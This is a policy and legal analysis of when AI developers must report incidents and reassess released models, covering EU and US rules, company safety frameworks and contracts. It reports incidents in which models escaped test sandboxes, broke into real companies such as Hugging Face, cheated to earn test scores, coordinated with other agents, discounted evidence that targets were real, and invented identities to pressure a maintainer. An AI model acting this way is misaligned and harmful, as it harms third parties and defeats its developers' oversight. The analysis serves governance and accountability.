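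Nobody can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. In a second study, which used data up to October, METR estimated that scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. As with the score of 48%, a central estimate just under the threshold doesn't justify much confidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

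The estimate had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it went from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic system card to about 1.7 in another, then to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. Outsiders who could test only public models would have missed the rise to 1.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

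Other researchers can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The measurements may also become less reliable, since the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

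Anthropic changed its position in stages across three versions of the documents for its planned share offering, which Zinner compared. On 26 October the company warned that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, but Anthropic must have seen the text earlier because it could request redactions. The 2 November amendment may therefore reflect those findings, though the timing doesn't prove it.

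On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models, so it did not concede that it had met the threshold in July. The day before, its system card for Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision, and the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still the August risk report.

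## Incidents and near misses as grounds for reassessment

An incident is something a model has done in real use, whereas test results estimate how it would behave there. Most rules on AI incidents require the developer to report the event to an authority. This duty to report can arise without a duty to reassess the model, and vice versa.

### Reporting and reassessment

A duty to report usually depends on harm. The developer has days to file the first report, which can be short because it mainly lets the authorities respond. The duty to reassess the model depends on what the event reveals about it, and reassessment can take months.

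Suppose a customer uses the model from the break-in example to test its own network. The model strays into a neighbouring company's network, reaches the heating controls, and stops. It damages nothing, so the developer may have nothing to report, but it has learned that its model doesn't reliably keep to its task. Conversely, if a model helps to cause a death, the developer must report it even if the model behaved exactly as the assessment had predicted.

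Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them with "possible corrective measures". The clause doesn't require providers to repeat their risk assessment afterwards.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to report critical safety incidents but not to reassess the model afterward. A developer's published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to these incidents, so an incident leads to reassessment only if the framework provides for it.

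### Which events count, and how fast developers must report them

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. DLA Piper (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

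| Rule | Event | Must harm occur? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Yes, though a breach of fundamental-rights obligations is enough | "Without undue delay" |
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | The breach itself may be enough | 5 days |
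| The Code | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| The Code | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes, with the same exception as Article 55 | 15 days |
| The Code | Near miss | No | None |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | In three of four categories | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, with the same definition | In three of four categories | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |

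The Code's periods start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The five-day period for cybersecurity breaches is the hardest to interpret, because Article 3(49) does not mention them. This period could add a new kind of reportable event for signatories, or it could set a deadline only for breaches that also cause one of the four harms.

The two state laws set a higher threshold for reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that lawmakers limited some categories to events that cause harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If thieves copied a developer's most powerful model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, California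 would not require a report, while the Code would require one within five days.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. No harm has to occur, but deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

California's 15-day deadline starts running when the developer discovers the incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's 72-hour deadline, from January 2027, can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

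### How the Code links incidents to reassessment

The Code is the only one of these texts that makes an incident a ground for reassessment, and it includes near misses. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that three of the Code's measures use the term "near miss", which never appears in the AI Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks and when they decide whether their framework is still adequate or whether something has "materially undermined" a Model Report.

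Developers can act only on near misses they notice and record. In the preamble to the safety chapter of the Code, published by the European Commission, signatories recognise that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident, so they agree to keep track of it beforehand. They also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case.

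Under the Code, an incident with a similar model, including another company's, is also grounds for reassessment. This makes sense because developers train their models in similar ways, so one company's accident may be the first warning for all of them. But a developer can respond to a competitor's incident only if it hears about it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals once a year. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after incidents. Reassessment in response to another company's incident therefore depends heavily on voluntary disclosure.

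### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and various credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

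An internal research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release" model, but added a week later that it was a research prototype "never intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

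Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends partly on the harm it caused. Nobody died, and OpenAI's account describes no lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The intrusion could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations if the private data included personal data, but neither is certain. It fits the Code's five-day category much better, since it was a cyberattack on another company's servers. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report it.

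*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The paper notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public.

### The dispute over the research exemption

In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying derives the opposing reading from three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these suggest that the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, begin only with release. Zhang calls this a structural gap and considers the law open to interpretation.

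Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases, so developers can't assume in-house models are exempt. The Act's preamble offers some support. It exempts a developer's own model from these duties when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, and a prototype that breaks into another company's servers may well affect them. But this passage qualifies a rule about when a model counts as placed on the market, and a preamble can't easily override the definition in the Act itself.

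One could also argue that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models did act on real systems, but the Act describes real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to run such a trial on Hugging Face.

The exemption is therefore a strong defence for the prototype but a much weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it covers research only "before" release. OpenAI could reply that it tested a version with fewer safeguards than the one it sells. But the Commission treats a provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the Code requires signatories to consider versions with few or no safeguards.

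GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement thus makes Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion easier to defend. If the prototype had acted alone and done the same damage, a duty to report would have been much harder to establish.

### What the incident revealed about GPT-5.6 Sol

The exemption hardly affects whether OpenAI had grounds to reassess GPT-5.6 Sol. The duty to reassess applies to the model on sale, and the evidence can come from anywhere, including exempt research. An exempt prototype may not count as a "similar model", because the Code's definition refers to general-purpose models. But the Code's listed grounds for reassessment are only examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident.

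The incident provided new evidence about both capabilities and propensities. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", referring to what GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models had achieved in simulated networks. An assessment that assumed real networks would be much harder to attack than simulated ones would therefore need revision.

OpenAI identified four propensities that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Customers also give models impossible tasks, often without knowing it, so this behaviour could matter outside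 security tests.

There is also evidence that the released product is safer. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. This is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but less so for companies that build their own agents on the model and write their own system prompts.

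OpenAI therefore had good reason to repeat its assessment of cyberattack and loss-of-control risks for GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the production safeguards. Nothing in its account suggests it needed to repeat its biology tests. In July the company said it would take the completed review to its safety committees under its Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs. The Code's similar-model ground is meant to prompt this kind of response, in which a company examines its own models after another company's accident.

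In each case, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. It extracted credentials and got access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
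- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

These events also fit the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July, which would put the reporting deadline at 29 July. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account does not mention a report to the AI Office.

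The research exemption again depends on whether each model was on the market at the time. Anthropic dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April but doesn't date each one. The January case is clearer, because Opus 4.6 was not yet on sale. Anthropic may never have had to report that intrusion, but by August customers had been using the model for months, so the evidence was relevant to reassessment regardless of the exemption.

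Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to believe that their targets were simulated. It also said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. On that view, little about the released products needed reassessing.

Opus 4.7's behaviour fits this explanation poorly. In all four runs that affected the first company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. In September, however, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

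By then, these incidents had contributed to the higher alignment risk rating in Anthropic's August risk report. This is the clearest case so far in which incidents during testing changed a developer's published assessment of models on sale.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a separate incident. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the worst incident, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure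 the maintainer to accept it.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute knew of no real-world harm, which makes this a near miss and probably not a serious incident. The legal position is almost the reverse of the Hugging Face case, where the damage was real but the main model was a prototype. Both models in this case had already been released, so the exemption for research before release would offer little protection, but there was probably no harm to report.

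The case still gave both developers a reason to reassess their models under the Code, and Anthropic had the stronger one. The institute stressed that the test conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that invited customers get Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safety classifiers. Anthropic argues that its standard safeguards would have blocked such behaviour, but this doesn't apply to those customers. For them, the assessment has to rely more on the model's restraint and on how carefully Anthropic chooses them.

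The 122 runs include runs by models that never misbehaved, so the rate of 10 in 122 does not give the rate for Mythos 5. To estimate the risk to the public, a developer would need the number of runs for each model, and preferably a repeat with ordinary safeguards.

### The same events under California law

None of these incidents fits California's definition of a critical safety incident well. They caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Mythos 5 deceived an outside maintainer, not its developer. Anthropic's models didn't need to deceive anyone to reach the internet, because a connection was open by mistake.

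The OpenAI case comes closest, because the models got around their developer's controls. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, so the exclusion for tests that elicit deception might not apply. But getting around a control is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which would help the state's argument.

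SB 53 avoids the EU's dispute over unreleased models. Its incident rules apply to any frontier model, released or not, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

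The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the European Commission was already in talks with both companies in early August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating them. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information.

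OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but did not say when it received the report or which provision OpenAI filed it under. Hennis doubts that the event met the definition in Article 3(49), since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. A company under this much scrutiny has little to gain from reading the definition narrowly, so the filing is weak evidence of what the law requires.

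Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A developer that had filed every incident report on time but left its assessments unchanged would have to explain why.

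On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

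People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory doesn't depend on whether any of them met the definition of a serious incident. Article 55 gives it some support by requiring providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission could argue that the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models on sale should have foreseen the danger of testing those models without their usual safeguards. To make the same argument about OpenAI's prototype, it would first have to show that the research exemption doesn't apply.

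## Triggers in company safety frameworks and in contracts

The Commission could more easily prove a failure of risk assessment if a developer had promised to retest a released model at a certain point and hadn't. Developers make such promises in their safety frameworks, and customers can sometimes get them by contract. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023.

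### What makes four companies test a model again

Anthropic now reassesses its models mostly at set intervals. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

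OpenAI relies more on changes to the model or its deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The framework applies to new frontier models. It also applies to an existing model if OpenAI changes how it deploys the model, for example by publishing the weights, so much that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply, or if a small update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has to run some tests before it can notice such a change.

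Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a further assessment of a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This leaves much to the company's judgement, as the dispute over Deep Think shows. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 adds a time limit, with a first-stage check at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. If the check finds advanced capabilities, a deeper assessment follows.

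The university's June result in the break-in example would affect these companies differently. Google DeepMind's rule for later versions would not apply, because there is no later version. Microsoft might find the higher score at its next check if its testers also allowed several attempts. Anthropic would have to consider the result by its next Risk Report.

OpenAI's triggers for reassessment depend on a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. The framework lists outside research and monitoring after release among the evidence OpenAI uses, and it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. But its wording is loose, since it says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

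### Effective compute and Anthropic's rule of 2023

Anthropic's policy is the best one for tracking how a single trigger has changed over time, because the company has kept every version online and explained most of the changes.

The first version used effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of compute used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer trains its next model with twice as many operations, using a method that needs only half the compute to reach the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

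A developer measures how performance improves as training compute grows, then finds how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model's results. Anthropic (2023) suggested measuring performance by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic planned to use data related to dangerous abilities, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

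Effective compute would catch some changes that the Commission's one-third test misses, such as distillation, because it rises with the model's performance.

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Later versions changed the length and effect of this time trigger.

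Anthropic chose the factor of four to leave a safety margin. It designed its tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. If a model just missed the warning level, the next test would come at four times that model's effective compute, and the dangerous level would still be about 1.5 times higher.

The 2023 policy also contained a clear trigger based on new information. If it became apparent that testers had not brought out a released model's full abilities, and that the model could pass the danger tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and then check existing uses for serious risks. Under such a rule, the developer in the break-in example would have had to stop new sales in June, without first deciding whether the result was "material".

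That developer might also have avoided the mistake. In its tests of autonomous abilities, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The March test allowed only one attempt.

### The change to six months

In October 2024 Anthropic split the process into two stages. It would run preliminary tests on new and existing models "as needed", and carry out a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive such an assessment. A model met that standard after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after accumulating "six months' worth of finetuning" and other elicitation methods. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment.

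Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Its record partly supports this. In a review of the policy's first year, which it still publishes, the company acknowledges finishing one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. Testing every six months may well be more useful if it makes the tests better.

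The new rule also had a better baseline, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, so small updates added up. Four updates that each raised effective compute by 40% would bring the total to 3.8 times the baseline, just under the trigger, and a fifth would pass it at 5.4 times.

But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from the time, called the rule weaker than the original. It objected in particular to the promise to test "routinely" and recommended a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, which would have been clearer. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time, so even an unchanged model should have qualified for a new assessment after half a year. However, the words "as needed" let the company decide whether to reassess an existing model at all.

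The compute trigger could also miss improvements made after pre-training, because the 2024 policy defined effective compute by comparing pretrained models. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most such improvements were worth more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered an assessment. Anthropic had no measure for these improvements and used elapsed time as the trigger instead.

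The rule about released models that testers had underestimated also came to cover more situations. If Anthropic determined that a model needed stronger safeguards and could not add them immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk, and in an extreme case replace the model with a weaker one. Unlike the 2023 rule, the new one did not require the company to stop new sales as a first step.

### The present rule

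Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the fourfold trigger. One of the two main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

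The other reason was competition. The old policy required safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to provide those safeguards alone. It also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

Only the first reason is an argument for testing less often. If every recent model passes a test, repeating it after another fourfold increase in compute adds almost no information. The second reason concerns what a company does after a bad result.

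| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Every fourfold increase | Fourfold increase since the last comprehensive assessment | No fixed multiple |
| Time | Every three months | Six months of accumulated improvements | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Judgement | Whether a warning was too cautious | The responsible officer may order an assessment | Whether a new model is "significantly more capable" |
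| Models already released | Stop new sales if testers underestimated a dangerous model | Preliminary tests "as needed" | Every public model in each report |

The current rule covers older models better than either earlier version did. In each report, Anthropic must present evidence about the capabilities and behaviour of every publicly available model, although it can analyse similar models together. It must also explain noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, which could include a change like the loosening of Fable 5's biology blocks.

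The policy does not require Anthropic to rerun its tests for each report, so a report could rely on a year-old result if the company still considered it valid. This avoids repeating tests unnecessarily, but readers have to check the date of each result.

Anthropic's commitment to respond to sudden evidence is weaker than it was in 2023. Between reports, it promises an analysis when it has a new, more capable model, including some that only its staff use, but not when someone discovers something about a model already on sale. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a university published a finding the day after that date, Anthropic could leave it out of that report and address it publicly in the next one, six months later, which would be about seven months after the finding appeared. Anthropic could respond sooner, and as a signatory of the Code it would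 have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time.

Anthropic can also change its thresholds as it approaches them. It revised the definition of the automated-research threshold in April and July 2026. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant, for example because other sources of progress are slowing down. Anthropic published and explained both changes, and it still declared the threshold met in November, so there is little sign that it was trying to avoid doing so.

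If a later Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed that threshold, and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report. Anthropic's November declaration did not rest on its current models, so it is unclear whether any model it had already released counts as having crossed the threshold.

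Opinions of the rewrite differ mainly over what the earlier promises meant. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its policy. A commenter replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on.

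GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more favourable. It supports the added transparency and says that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but it notes that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". About once a year, an outside party will also review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That review could establish that a report was late, but it would not assess whether the report's conclusion was right.

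### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite followed evidence that OpenAI's model Astra was close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening the isolation of its research systems.

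The company then revised its assessment of Astra without waiting for the new framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explains that after first warning that the model might reach the Critical level, OpenAI gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations, and came to believe that Astra did. New information changed the assessment in this case, but OpenAI was still preparing the model's release, when a company would be testing it anyway.

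Later changes concentrated on the period before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those aviation and nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to set out the practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, described reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

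These are change triggers, and they apply earlier than most. They would catch a dangerous training run before anyone outside the company could use the resulting model. They would not require OpenAI to reassess a model it has already released and isn't training further, because such a model doesn't pass through any of these stages.

Outside assessors may play a larger role in evaluating released models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could find problems that the university in the break-in example would miss because it worked from outside. OpenAI would still have to decide whether a finding justified a new assessment.

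### When a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies only to the framework that the law requires, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet that requirement.

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) drew a similar distinction when it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own practices, including those that go beyond the law.

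As a result, the most specific promises may be the hardest to enforce. If Anthropic published a Risk Report after eight months instead of six, California's attorney general could not rely on the Responsible Scaling Policy alone, because the compliance framework would have to contain the same promise. If OpenAI ignored the June result, the attorney general would struggle to show that it had breached a statement that assessment "may" continue after release.

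The attorney general would have a better argument from another part of OpenAI's document, which states that OpenAI records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. If OpenAI had recorded no such conditions, it would have broken a definite promise. If it had recorded them and one came true, the attorney general would have a stronger case, although recording a condition doesn't commit OpenAI to act on it.

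When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that developers would be publicly accountable for their commitments or face monetary penalties. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. ARI adds that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a released model has no duty under the law to reduce it. Anthropic's and ARI's descriptions are both accurate, since the state can penalise a breach only if it learns of it.

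The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the compliance framework. If a company falsely claimed in a voluntary report to have retested a model, the state could act on that claim even though the company had no duty to retest it.

Under the EU's Code, the binding text is the full safety framework that a signatory gives to the AI Office. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary, and the full version may contain firmer retesting rules. A signatory must implement the full framework and check its own adherence, so the AI Office could treat a missed retest as evidence that the company had not met its duties under Article 55. The public, which sees only the summary, might never know which commitment the company had broken.

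Consumer protection law can also apply to voluntary promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their choices. It has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the company has advertised that the code binds it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy.

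A promise to publish a report every six months is firm and easy to verify, but a promise to analyse "significantly more capable" models is much harder to test. In both systems, the larger obstacle is showing that the promise affects consumers' decisions, since few people read a developer's retesting policy before choosing a chatbot. A company that advertises its products as unusually safe would face more legal risk.

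### What contracts require when a model changes

A customer can use a contract to require retesting without relying on a regulator, but developers' own frameworks use contracts mainly to protect the developer's safety measures. Anthropic's 2023 policy required contracts with distributors to hold the distributors to the same or similar safety measures. The current policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with it. Neither rule gives a customer the right to a new test.

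Standard terms for online model services deal mostly with availability. Developers usually offer fixed versions, often labelled with a date, alongside general names that they switch to newer versions over time. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" label. OpenAI offered dated versions so customers could keep a model's behaviour consistent. These arrangements give customers time to test a replacement themselves, but don't require the developer to test it for them.

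Even when the model version is fixed, the developer may change the filters that block dangerous requests without changing the weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Public buyers in the EU can use stronger terms. In 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the Commission updated its model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Buyers can choose to attach the clauses to an ordinary contract. The clauses follow the AI Act's approach to risk management and substantial modification, so the supplier's duties continue after delivery. A supplier that has reason to think the system no longer conforms to the clauses must correct the problem and inform the buyer.

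The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI instructs US federal agencies to seek contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components to a product. Its December 2025 memorandum on language models calls for documentation such as model cards, and a channel for users' complaints. Agencies had until March 2026 to adapt their procurement policies. The memoranda bind agencies, so a vendor has a duty only once the agency has written one into the contract. A duty to give notice doesn't include retesting, which the agency must request separately or do itself.

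### A hospital whose supplier switches models

Suppose a public hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Before accepting it, the hospital checks 500 drafts and finds medication errors in 2% of them. The supplier later moves the tool to a newer model without telling anyone. The drafts read better, but the error rate rises to 5%. At 200 discharges a week, faulty drafts increase from 4 to 10, and doctors who have come to trust the tool may miss some of the errors.

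| Clause in the hospital's contract | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| General right to update the product | Nothing |
| Notice of changes to AI components | Warn the hospital before the switch |
| Fixed model version | Return to the old model while its developer still offers it |
| New test after every model change, with a 3% error limit | Run the test and withdraw the new model when it fails |
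| Right to leave after a material change | Let the hospital end the contract without a penalty |

Notice helps only if the hospital has the staff to act on it. The wording also matters, because the supplier could argue that the tool has no new "feature", since it still drafts summaries, but could hardly deny that the underlying model is a component.

A fixed version protects the hospital until the developer retires the model. If the hospital's contract requires 90 days' notice of a change and the developer gives the supplier only 60, the supplier will be in breach as soon as the developer announces the retirement. A careful supplier would start testing a successor model as soon as it comes out.

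As with the hiring tool, a substantial modification clause based on the AI Act's definition would raise the question of whether the original assessment foresaw new model versions. The hospital can avoid that argument if the contract requires a test for every model change.

The test clause is the most useful in this case because it specifies a measure and a limit, but it also needs a sample size. If the new model's true error rate were 3.5%, a test on 500 drafts would still show 3% or less about three times in ten. In a test on 50 drafts, this unacceptable model would be even more likely to pass.

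The right to leave gives the hospital more bargaining power, but it does little for patients in the short run. The hospital may need months to buy and install another product, and a competitor's product may use the same model. The right works better when combined with a duty to restore the old version in the meantime.

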